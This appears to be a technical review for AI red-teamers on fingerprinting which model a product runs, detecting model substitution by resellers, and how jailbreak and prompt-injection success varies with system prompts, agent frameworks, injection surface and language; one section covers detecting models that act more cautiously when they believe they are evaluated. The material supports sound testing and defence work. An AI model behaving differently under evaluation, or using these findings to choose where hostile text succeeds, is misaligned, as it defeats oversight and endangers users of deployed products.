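A tester who knows which model a product runs on can start from past attack results on that model. But many product builders keep the model's name private, and some sellers give a false one. The tester then has to identify the model from its replies, and if they get it wrong, they will use the wrong vulnerability profile.

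### Matching replies to known models

Asking a model for its name is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a false answer. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gave its name as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B gave its developer as DeepMind.

Black-box fingerprinting identifies a model from its replies. The tester sends probes, compares the replies with references collected earlier from known models, and names the closest match. A good probe draws different replies from different models, but similar replies from the same model under different system prompts and temperatures. Probes that are weak alone can still help in combination, so LLMmap sends eight and uses a trained classifier to examine all the replies together. In its original tests, LLMmap picked the right version out of 42 more than 95% of the time.

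A tester with access to a model's parameters can identify it almost perfectly, because separate training runs produce different parameter values. Replies contain less information. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's calculations discard much of the detail about its parameters before it produces text, and that random word choice adds noise. The paper's method, ZeroPrint, replaces words in a prompt with near-synonyms and measures how the reply changes, which should reveal more than the reply alone.

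### Accuracy under realistic system prompts

A product's filters can flag or reject fixed probes. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) ran LLMmap's eight probes through filters like those in products. One filter classed four of the probes as jailbreak attempts. Another checked each probe against the subjects of 18 assistants and rejected 133 of the 144 combinations as off topic.

With AdaptPrint, the tester instead starts by asking the product an ordinary question about its subject. Each candidate model then answers the same question, continues the product's answer from partway through, and answers a follow-up question about that answer. The closest candidate is the one whose text best matches the product's in wording and meaning. A model tends to continue its own writing much as it did the first time, so this comparison depends less on the hidden system prompt.

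Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 system prompts, some longer than 2,000 characters. The main test used a list of 27 candidate models and references from a single general system prompt. An easier test listed only the 12 target models and also gave LLMmap and ZeroPrint references from the other system prompts.

| Method | First choice correct, 27 candidates | Right model in top three, 27 candidates | First choice correct, 12 candidates |
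|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 63.9% | 57.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 69.0% | 78.2% |
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 90.3% | 87.0% |

LLMmap's accuracy of 36.6% is far below its original 95%, but the two studies used different models, system prompts and references. AdaptPrint's accuracy was 80.6% with three opening questions and between 56% and 66% with only one. Even with three, a tester who copied the attack record of AdaptPrint's first choice would have used the wrong model's record about one time in five.

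Fine-tuned models are harder to identify. Li and colleagues tested two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B under six settings each, and AdaptPrint ranked the original Llama model first in 8 of the 12 cases.

Testers can also identify a model that they can't question directly. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy computer services for AI agents to attack. To obtain passwords or keys, an agent had to state which model it used and write short texts, such as a record of a change. The researchers relied on the stated name if it looked valid and on the writing style if it didn't. They picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time. When they told agents to give a false model name, the stated names became unreliable, but the writing still helped identify the model.

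### Models that are on no list

These accuracy figures are for closed-list identification, in which the right answer is always among the candidates. In open-list identification, the tester can also conclude that the model matches none of them. Testers need that option because no list is complete. AdaptPrint's 27 candidates include no model from Anthropic, so a tester who had to pick one would wrongly conclude that any product built on Claude uses another vendor's model.

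Suppose a tester examines 100 products, and 20 of them run models that aren't on the list. A closed-list method that is right 80% of the time on listed models would correctly name the model in 64 products. The tester would use the wrong attack record for the other 36, including the 20 whose models the method could not have named.

The program may also report high confidence in a baseless match. Suppose the list contains only models A and C from the first section's invented table, and the program turns each distance d into a probability with

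P(A) = e^(−d_A) / (e^(−d_A) + e^(−d_C)).

A copy of A might be at a distance of 1 from A's reference and 6 from C's, which gives P(A) = 99.3%. An unknown model at distances of 20 and 25 gets the same probability, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two distances. The tester would use A's row and expect role-play to work 60% of the time and encoded text 10%, although the unknown model resembles neither A nor C.

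Something like this may have happened in an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used LLMmap to check 24 endpoints, the addresses at which a service offers a particular model to other software. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But their distances from GLM-4-9B's reference were 20.9 and 23.5, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from GPT-5's reference. These results are good evidence that the endpoints weren't behaving like GPT-5, but much weaker evidence that they were running GLM-4-9B. A tester who copied GLM-4-9B's attack record could be using the record of a model unrelated to the one actually running.

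To allow for unlisted models, Li and colleagues accept AdaptPrint's first choice only if it scores clearly higher than the second. Requiring a larger gap rejects more unlisted models, but also more correct matches. They don't use a single minimum score because typical scores vary from one product to another.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses a different rule in IRIS, a method for detecting a substitute model that handles some of an endpoint's requests. IRIS does not name the substitute if the probability of the best match is lower than is usual for known models.

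Neither rule would detect the unknown model in the invented example, because its gap and probability are as high as those of a genuine copy of A. The tester would also have to check whether a distance of 20 is normal for a genuine copy.

### Checking a model against its own record

Often the tester already has a model name and wants to know whether the endpoint still behaves like the model in the record. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried three tests for this in their item response study, using the safety benchmarks on which they had estimated the models' abilities.

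The most detailed test compares individual results. The researchers sent 500 selected prompts to 16 endpoints and matched the new responses with earlier ones. They identified 13 of the 14 distinct models and declined to distinguish between two catalogue entries that seem to be the same model under different names. The two entries' results differed on 8.0–9.4% of prompts, slightly less than each entry's own results differed between runs.

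A shorter test uses only 40 prompts to estimate a model's ability. Such a test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. A tester who doesn't know which benchmark separates a pair may need to run several of these tests. None would distinguish the remaining 41 pairs, 17 of which consist of models from different vendors. But the two models in each of these pairs gave different results on at least 284 of the roughly 5,000 prompts, so comparing results prompt by prompt could still tell them apart.

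The same study looked for models that behave more cautiously when they are being evaluated. Such a model could pass a safety test and then give harmful answers in use, leaving a false-safe error in the attack record. The researchers induced this behavior with system prompts that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, the extra caution applied to every prompt, to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a certain phrase appeared.

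One test looks for unlikely patterns, such as a model that resists difficult prompts but fails easy ones. With a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% of runs in which the model was cautious in one category and 97% of runs with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious about everything, because such a model looks like an ordinary, stricter one. A second test, which compares the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate, caught 84% of the runs with caution about everything. Together, the two tests caught 94–97% of each kind of run.

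Each kind of run was repeated only about 30 times. A tester who acts on either alarm will also wrongly flag at least 10% of ordinary models. More importantly, these models were only following a prompt. Models trained to evade the tests might be harder to catch, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not study them.

A tester who compares old and new results also has to know how much results vary by chance. When the researchers repeated the same prompts on the same endpoints, a median of 2.8% of results changed on Do-Not-Answer, which uses a stable judge. On TruthfulQA, whose judge is sensitive to small changes in wording, the median was 25%.

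One endpoint's TruthfulQA results changed on 33.6% of prompts over two months. The researchers estimated that chance would explain only 2.0% for this endpoint, so they concluded that the model's behaviour had changed. The evidence would be much weaker if the right comparison were the 25% typical of other endpoints.

### How often models change behind one name

A provider can change what an endpoint runs without changing its name. It may update the model, send requests to a different one, or quantise the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save money. Testers can look for such changes without identifying the model. Change detection should pick up any difference, whereas fingerprinting, which identifies the model, should ignore small differences between copies of the same model.

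In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the reply's most likely first tokens (words or parts of words). These probabilities vary a little between requests, so they looked for large shifts in the averages. In laboratory tests, the method could often detect a single step of further training.

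They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrived at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 35% chance of changing at least once within six months of a test. The rate ranged across providers from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 a year on Fireworks. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

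The method works only where providers return probabilities, as about 23% of the reachable endpoints on the model marketplace OpenRouter did. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a method that needs only the text of the reply. They look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the reply, so that even a slight change to the model can make the reply start with the same one every time. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight.

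That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. The period was short, though, and the researchers had favoured cheap endpoints, which may change more often. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the changes. The provider began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. A tester who reused the old record would have applied it to a model twice the size.

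Many changes are probably much smaller. In the IRIS study, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of providers offering the same model and found measurable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and to differences in the low-level code that runs the model. Neither monitoring study measured attack success before and after a change, so a detected change is a reason to repeat some attacks but doesn't show that the vulnerability profile has changed. Changes can also be accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

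### Substitution by resellers

Unofficial resellers are a greater risk because they have a financial reason to replace an expensive model with a cheap one. In the shadow-API audit, 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) most resembled a model other than the one advertised, and three more were closest to the advertised model but unusually far from it. In seven of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was another model from the same vendor. In a controlled test, the method wrongly flagged only 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches.

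*KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, found that 7 of 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms were inconsistent with the official model. Both audits were small and covered particular resellers, so neither gives a mismatch rate for the whole market or for official services.

A reseller may also replace the model for only some requests. If a share ε of requests goes to a substitute, the measured ASR is

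(1 − ε) × ASR of the advertised model + ε × ASR of the substitute.

If an attack succeeds 5% of the time on the advertised model and 60% of the time on a substitute, and the provider diverts 30% of requests to the substitute, the tester would measure a success rate of 21.5%, which matches neither model's rate. A short fingerprinting session could easily miss the substitute. If the provider diverts 10% of requests at random, there is a 43% chance that eight probes will all reach the advertised model.

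IRIS is meant for this situation. The tester repeatedly asks for random numbers or strings, which each model produces with its own biases, and counts the replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. For pairs of models that differed enough on these probes, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time when 30% of requests were diverted to another model, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. When the substitute was on IRIS's list, the method also estimated the diverted share to within about four percentage points.

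Providers can also spoof a fingerprint, so a match doesn't prove which model is deployed. Even a genuine match doesn't guarantee the expected attack results. In the shadow-API audit, all three endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model, and one was almost as close to the reference as Google's own endpoint. But when Zhang and colleagues tried an attack that scrambles the text of a request, the official model's average harmfulness score was 0.90 out of 1, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. A tester who attributed a reseller's result to Google's model would have underestimated how vulnerable it was to this attack.

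## Why can a correctly identified model still get the wrong profile?

Even if a tester knows exactly which model a product runs on, and the provider hasn't changed it since the last test, the model's attack record describes only particular test conditions. Testers usually send hostile text by one route, write it in English and use a short system prompt or none. The product may differ on all of these points. In most experiments, the size of the resulting change in ASR depends on the model, and sometimes its direction does too, so the tester can't rely on measuring the change once and applying the same correction to every model's old records.

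### The system prompt

Helm and colleagues, whose behavioural map places models by their answers, also measured how much a system prompt alone can change a model's attack results. They chose Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with an ASR close to the median of their collection. Another model wrote 100 system prompts of the kinds product builders use. Some set safety rules, and others set a persona, a tone, an output format or a specialist subject. The researchers ran all 2,622 attack prompts under each one.

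The ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across system prompts. With so many attack prompts, the random error in each rate is only about two points, so almost all of the range comes from the system prompts. But some of it may reflect how the model worded its refusals rather than how often it refused. The main judge was keyword matching, and a model told to speak as a character or answer in a fixed format may refuse without using any of the listed phrases. The experiment also covered only one small model, and larger ones may vary less.

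Finding the more susceptible configurations is still possible with a few probes, but less efficient than finding the more susceptible models. On the measure used earlier, where a perfect ranking scores 1, the map combined with direct sampling scored 0.62 with five probes, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with 50. On the collection of different models, the same method scored 0.84 with ten. A tester would therefore need roughly five times as many probes to rank one model's configurations about as well as different models, and would have to send them to the finished products.

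The same system prompt can also affect models differently. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) had 11 models act as email agents that decide whether to follow the links in a message. Each model judged 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones under ten system prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt prioritized security, and 97% when it prioritized efficiency. Adding one permission increased the share of legitimate emails that one model blocked by 2.6 percentage points, and the share that another blocked by 65. Narrow instructions about which warning signs to look for made some models already good at the task up to 19 points worse.

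These were synthetic emails meant to fool people, so the rates don't apply to jailbreaks. But the results suggest that a tester can't measure a system prompt's effect on one model and assume the same effect on another.

### Filters and agent software

An attack record may reflect a content filter more than the model behind it. In the collection that Helm and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 0.0%, but most of its replies to attacks were short block messages from a content filter, not the model's own refusals. The same model could have a different rate in a product without that filter.

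Agents need more software around the model. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks, programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. They hid hostile text in skill files (instructions an agent treats as working procedures), emails or web pages.

| Framework | Skill files | Emails | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55% | 45% | 20% | 40% |
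| NemoClaw | 58% | 58% | 21% | 46% |
| Nanobot | 50% | 63% | 33% | 49% |

A tester who ordered tests by the OpenClaw results would start with skill files on Nanobot, even though email attacks succeeded more often there. But the benchmark has only 40 cases per route, so chance could explain much of the difference between frameworks.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used much more data, with about 60,000 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The choice of framework explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. But on a test of whether models flatter the user, one framework, which splits a question among several copies of the model, made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 do 18.8 points better. Opposite changes like these cancel in an average over models.

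The benchmarks measured qualities such as bias and truthfulness, not resistance to attacks. Part of the effect also came from the test format, because the framework often dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the question on. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) found that prompt injection succeeded between 42% and 69% of the time across four combinations of model and web-agent software. It concluded that neither the model nor the software alone predicts the combination's profile, although four combinations are few for such a general conclusion.

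### Where the hostile text arrives

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) changed only the attack surface. They gave agents built on 13 models ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Each agent had access to an attacker-controlled tool. The researchers put the same hostile text either in the tool's output or in its description, which a model reads before choosing a tool. The table gives attack success rates for six of the models, averaged over the four domains.

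| Model | Text in the tool's output | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the second safest of the 13 models when attacked through tool outputs, but the most vulnerable when attacked through tool descriptions. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%) changed order between the two surfaces. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on one surface barely predicted its rank on the other. Based on the published rates, Gemini 3 Flash was involved in 11 of the 35 reversals. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs (35%) still changed order.

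A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. All 403 attempts against GPT-5.4 through tool outputs failed, which is enough to be 95% confident that the true success rate under those conditions is below 1%. Applying that result to tool descriptions would still have been a false-safe error, and more tests through tool outputs would never have revealed it.

Sakib and colleagues also checked whether one correction could work for all models. They first fitted

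logit(P) = model + surface + task domain + attacker's goal,

where P is the chance of success and each term is a fixed amount added for that factor. They then let the surface term differ between models, which improved the fit far more than chance could explain. The surface alone accounted for almost none of the variation, because it raised success on some models and lowered it on others. Differences in how models responded to particular attacker's goals were larger still, so a tester can't ignore the content of an attack either.

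Most models, however, didn't have a large hidden weakness. For each model and domain, the researchers measured how far the tool-output rate fell below the higher of the two rates. The average shortfall was 9.1 points, but the median model's was only 1.4. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the average was 2.1. The shortfall was small partly because nine of the 13 models were more vulnerable through tool outputs, the surface that testers use most. Testing only tool descriptions would have underestimated the higher rate by 15 points on average.

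A model's riskier surface was also partly predictable. Sakib and colleagues used results from three domains to predict it in the fourth, and were right in 76.9% of 52 cases (95% interval 59.6% to 92.3%). Always choosing tool outputs would have been right in 60% to 65% of cases, depending on how one counts three ties. Testing the predicted surface gave an average ASR of 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for always testing tool outputs and 46.5% for a perfect choice. The published rates imply that the whole gain over tool outputs came from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, and that the average ASR for the other 11 models was slightly lower than with tool outputs. So the method is useful mainly for catching a few severe weaknesses.

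The prediction needs earlier results for the same model or its relatives. When the researchers chose the surface using only results from other vendors' models, the average attack success rate fell to 30.5%, below the rate for always testing tool outputs. Trying five task-attack pairs on both surfaces worked much better, recovering 73% of the possible gain.

All the main results come from one hostile text with different goals inserted. In a small repeat with new scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable on the same surfaces as before. Llama 3.3 70B switched to the other surface, with attacks succeeding 25% of the time through outputs and 75% through descriptions. Wei and colleagues also found that, in OpenClaw, their five models ranked in the same order for skill files, emails and web pages, although the hostile texts differed between the three.

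Even "a tool's output" may be too broad a category. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed the same text in 36 parts of agents' working environments and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. GPT-5.4 followed the text 2.6 times as often in a project's documentation as in its code or data files. GPT-4o followed it 55–64% of the time in web pages and reviews, but only 19–36% in emails. The riskiest places varied from model to model.

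An agent can also seem resistant because it never sees the attack. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the documentation files in fewer than 5% of runs, but when it did, it often followed the attack text. The attack success rate over all runs would be low for those files, but could rise sharply in a product that tells the agent to read the documentation first.

Defences can change a profile just as unevenly. Sakib and colleagues tested a defence that repeats the user's request to the agent, using banking tasks and three models. It cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18% to 10%, but the rate for attacks through descriptions was 51% without the defence and 55% with it.

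### The language of the attack

A model's profile in English can be a poor predictor of its profile in other languages. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages. One of their attacks combines rules against refusing with an automatically found string. The table shows how often this attack succeeded on 200 harmful requests.

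| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Spanish | 7.5% | 14.5% | 98.5% |
| German | 30.5% | 30.5% | 99% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 45% | 92% |
| Arabic | 17% | 8% | 97.5% |
| Turkish | 5% | 44% | 94.5% |
| Korean | 18.5% | 16.5% | 89.5% |
| Bengali | 82% | 13% | 88% |
| Swahili | 37.5% | 47.5% | 83% |
| Telugu | 38.5% | 16% | 71% |

On GPT-4o, the same attack succeeded 5% of the time in Turkish and 82% in Bengali. On Sonnet 4, it never succeeded in English but succeeded almost half the time in Swahili. Sonnet 4 did much worse than GPT-4o in Turkish and much better in Bengali, so which model looks safer depends on the language. Across the ten languages, the correlation between the attack's success rates on the two models is practically zero. A second set of 520 requests gave similar extremes, so they aren't specific to the first set.

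The effect of language also depends on the attack. On GPT-4o, unmodified requests succeeded 3% to 8% of the time in every language. Another attack, which rewrites the request in formal logic, succeeded 44% to 65% of the time. A tester who compared languages using only these two would have missed the weakness in Bengali.

Some models are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five vendors in ten languages. Most of the configurations were the same models at different temperatures. Of the 61, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

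Language can change which model is most vulnerable and which attacks work best, even between two widely spoken languages. For *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), people translated 363 attacks from English into Mexican Spanish. The success rate of the text-only versions fell from 55% to 33% on Mistral's Pixtral Large but rose from 31% to 36% on Alibaba's Qwen Omni, making Qwen Omni the more vulnerable of the two. Role-play became less effective in Spanish, while attacks that relied on visibly harmful images became more effective. Different people rated the English and Spanish answers, but one group being stricter overall wouldn't explain why some attacks became more effective and others less effective.

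Poor translation can distort these comparisons, because a model may give a harmless answer to a prompt it can't understand. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, compared automated attacks with human testers in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and found that human testers raised the average success rate from 59.8% to 75.8%. They attribute the gain to better translation, though people may also have been better at steering the conversation. A low success rate from machine-translated attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in that language.

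Other results suggest that language often matters much less. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared safety scores in English with scores across four languages, including English. Among the 12 models without perfect scores, the average drop was only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.12, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because English makes up a quarter of the combined set, the drop in the other three languages alone would be a third larger, or 0.16 for that model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both measures. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found that language had little effect on attacks that build up over several messages to an agent, and no clear effect on GPT-5.1.

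Atil and colleagues tested older models, and the attack whose success varied most between languages was a fixed prompt tuned for GPT-4o. Large differences between languages may therefore be less common with newer models or with attacks that adapt to the target. These differences are also partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues used item response theory to forecast which prompts would get unsafe answers in a language left out of the data. Their forecast gave an unsafe case a higher risk than a safe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

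### What coarse classes leave out

Even a record made under the right conditions can give a poor forecast if the tester reduces it to a class label. Suppose the tester sorts models by average ASR into low, medium and high risk. In the invented table from the first section, models A to D all average 35%, so they would share a class. The class average would lie between 32.5% and 37.5% for every attack family, but on role-play and encoded text every model is at least 15 points away from it. A tester who followed the class average would start with encoded text, which has the highest average but is the least successful attack on both A and B.

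Grouping models by their whole profile would separate A and B from C and D, but real models may not form such clear groups. Helm and colleagues divided 82 models into three clusters, but 67 fell into one of them, and four or five clusters fitted the data almost as well. The most susceptible quarter of the 79 models with complete results contains about 20 models. Only 15 models lie outside the large cluster, so at least four of those 20 must be in it. The same is true of the least susceptible quarter, so a single average for the large cluster can't describe both groups.

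Coarse groups can still be good enough for choosing a defence. Helm and colleagues tuned a defence for each of 23 models, in the form of an example refusal placed before each request. They then gave each of 15 other models the defence from its nearest neighbour on the map. Using only three representative models to supply the defences kept 93% of the benefit. But one defence can help many models whose weaknesses differ, so this result doesn't show that three groups are enough to predict how often attacks succeed on each model.

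Sorting models into classes loses information about how they differ. If models' susceptibility follows a bell curve and the tester replaces each model's value with its class average, two equal-sized classes keep 64% of the variance between models, three keep 79%, and four keep 86%. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions* describes a similar loss in a study of weight gain in pregnancy, where splitting body mass index into two groups was like discarding about a third of the data. A vulnerability profile has a separate rate for each attack family, so a few classes will usually lose more information than they would on a single scale.

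Boundaries between classes can also cause errors. If "high risk" means an attack success rate (ASR) above 30%, models with rates of 29% and 31% get different labels, while models with rates of 31% and 90% get the same one. A model can also land in the wrong class by chance. One with a true ASR of 25% has about a one in six chance of exceeding 30% in a test of 50 attempts. If the low and high classes average 15% and 60%, that small measurement error would raise the model's forecast from 15% to 60%.

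The result also depends on the cut-off the tester applies to the success rates. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, warns that different cut-offs can give different results. It says that doctors need categories to make decisions, but that the statistical analysis doesn't need them. A tester can likewise keep the original success rates and apply a cut-off only when deciding whether to run a test.

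Models can share a class for different reasons. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* grades systems on their rate of harmful answers under attack, relative to a reference system. It notes that a low rate on encoded requests may mean that a system couldn't decode them, not that it recognised and refused them. After an upgrade, a system that couldn't decode the requests might therefore start answering them, while one with the same grade that had refused them might stay safe.

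## What does a wrong profile cost, and how can testers limit the damage?

A false alarm makes a model look weaker than it is, but it wastes only the tester's time and queries, and the tester can correct the forecast when the attacks fail. A false-safe error, which makes a model look stronger than it is, does more harm because the mistake can last until someone attacks the product.

The risk of wrongly clearing a model depends on how common susceptible models are and how accurate the classifier is. Suppose a tester uses a classifier based on a few probes, fully tests the models it flags as susceptible, and clears the rest. The classifier catches 80% of the susceptible models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The table shows the expected results for 100 models.

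| Susceptible models | Models cleared | Susceptible among those cleared | Models flagged | False alarms among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 | 2 (2%) | 17 | 9 (53%) |
| 25 | 72.5 | 5 (7%) | 27.5 | 7.5 (27%) |
| 50 | 55 | 10 (18%) | 45 | 5 (11%) |

Helm and colleagues tested detection of the most susceptible quarter of models, which fixed the share of susceptible models at about 25%. A tester who uses an absolute cut-off, such as an attack success rate above 30%, doesn't know in advance what share of models will exceed it, and a new attack technique could raise that share suddenly. The classifier may also catch fewer than 80% of susceptible models if the new models differ from the ones its developers used.

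Skipping the full test saves money on average only if the test costs more than the chance of a miss multiplied by the cost of a miss. If 25 in 100 models are susceptible, a miss would have to cost less than 14.5 full tests, or less than 5.5 if 50 are susceptible. At the average price per query in Helm and colleagues' defence experiments, their full test would cost about $2 per model, so skipping it would make sense only if missing a susceptible model cost less than about $25. The case for skipping is stronger when a full test involves human attackers or long agent tasks.

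### Why a small average error isn't enough

Researchers usually judge forecasts by their average error, which can hide a serious miss. Suppose a tester has two forecasts of a model's attack success rate for ten attack families. Forecast X is 5 percentage points too high for every family. Forecast Y is exactly right for nine families but predicts 0% for the tenth, where the true rate is 40%. Y has the lower average error (4 points against 5), but a tester who relied on it would skip attacks that work 40% of the time.

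An attacker can choose which attack family to use and, as Helm and colleagues point out, needs only one prompt that works. A forecast therefore has to be right about every family the tester skips. If each "safe" verdict has an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that 20 verdicts are all correct is about 36%.

If testers will use a forecast to decide which tests to skip, the forecaster should report how many vulnerable families the method would have cleared and how large its worst underestimates were. A typical error can also hide large differences between models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted benchmark scores, the error for individual models varied by a factor of about 40.

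### Attackers who adapt

Even an accurate forecast applies only to the kind of attack in the record. If the record contains fixed prompts, the forecast estimates how often those prompts will work, but a real attacker can read the model's reply, change the prompt and try again.

Defences can look much stronger against fixed attacks than against attacks that adapt to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on the small model Qwen3-4B, first with fixed attacks and then with attacks that changed in response to the results. The defences that did best against the fixed attacks kept success rates low, but the adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human and automated attackers who adapted to their targets fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

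Results against one adaptive attacker may not apply to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a guard model cut the success rate of one automated search on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard, using about one-thirtieth of the search budget.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on recent Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Six fixed ways of disguising a request succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. A tree search, in which another model revises the prompt and develops the most promising versions, succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively. Part of this gap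 arises because each search could send many prompts but counted as one attempt.

A tester who had only the results for fixed disguises might have cleared both models. A short adaptive test would have helped, since about half of the tree search's successes came in its first round. A low forecast based on fixed attacks is best read as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

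Testers can also use a profile to choose a defence, so a wrong profile may lead them to the wrong one. Helm and colleagues tested this with example refusals, having chosen the best of 220 for each of 23 models. They gave other models the example chosen for their nearest neighbour on the behavioural map, for a model from the same vendor, or for a model picked at random.

The vendor's name was a poor guide to which defence to use. On the 30 models that had a same-vendor source, the nearest neighbour's defence lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points under keyword matching, compared with 28.6 for the same-vendor defence. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Under keyword matching, the nearest neighbour's defence did better on 14 models and worse on eight, and the same-vendor defence did no better than one from a random model.

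The benefit of matching defences to models was small, however. On the 15 models that received every defence, using the nearest neighbour's defence lowered the ASR by 27.6 points under keyword matching, while giving all 15 the single best defence would have lowered it by 28.2. Under the other judge, both reductions were 15.0 points. The researchers could identify the best defence only after testing every defence on these models, but the result suggests that finding a good defence mattered more than matching it to a profile.

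These defences also made models refuse many harmless requests. When the source models used their own best example, the share of harmless requests they answered fell from 73% to 41% as judged by keyword matching, and from 68% to 47% as judged by GPT-4o mini. On attacks that the researchers hadn't used to choose the example, ASR fell by about as much as harmless refusals rose. The examples seem to have made the models more reluctant to answer requests in general, without making them much better at recognising harm.

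A tester who responds to a false alarm by adding a borrowed defence makes the product less useful to ordinary users, in exchange for protection it may not have needed. Helm and colleagues found no significant difference in refusals of harmless requests between defences from neighbours, from the same vendor and from random models, so choosing a better match didn't avoid the problem. Testers should measure these refusals before and after adding any borrowed defence.

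### Testing the forecasting method on unfamiliar models

Before relying on a forecasting method, a tester should check it on the kind of model it will have to predict. If the next model may come from a new vendor, the tester should hold out all of one vendor's models at a time instead of splitting the old models at random.

Testing on later and stronger models is just as important. Bowyer and colleagues used the weaker models in their data to build predictors of benchmark scores, then tested them on the strongest 30%. Nearly all the methods that exploited patterns among the older models predicted less accurately than taking the average score on a random sample of questions. The exception, AIPW, was among the less accurate methods when old and new models were similar. A tester who compared methods only on similar models would probably have rejected AIPW, even though it held up best when the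 models changed.

A single test on later models may also give a lucky result. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* repeated the test over several release periods, each time predicting eight new models' results from those of earlier models. The method did consistently well on coding and cybersecurity, but it failed to beat the baseline on mathematics and science in four of ten periods. A forecaster with several years of attack records could do the same and check the worst period as well as the average.

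### Abstaining and giving intervals

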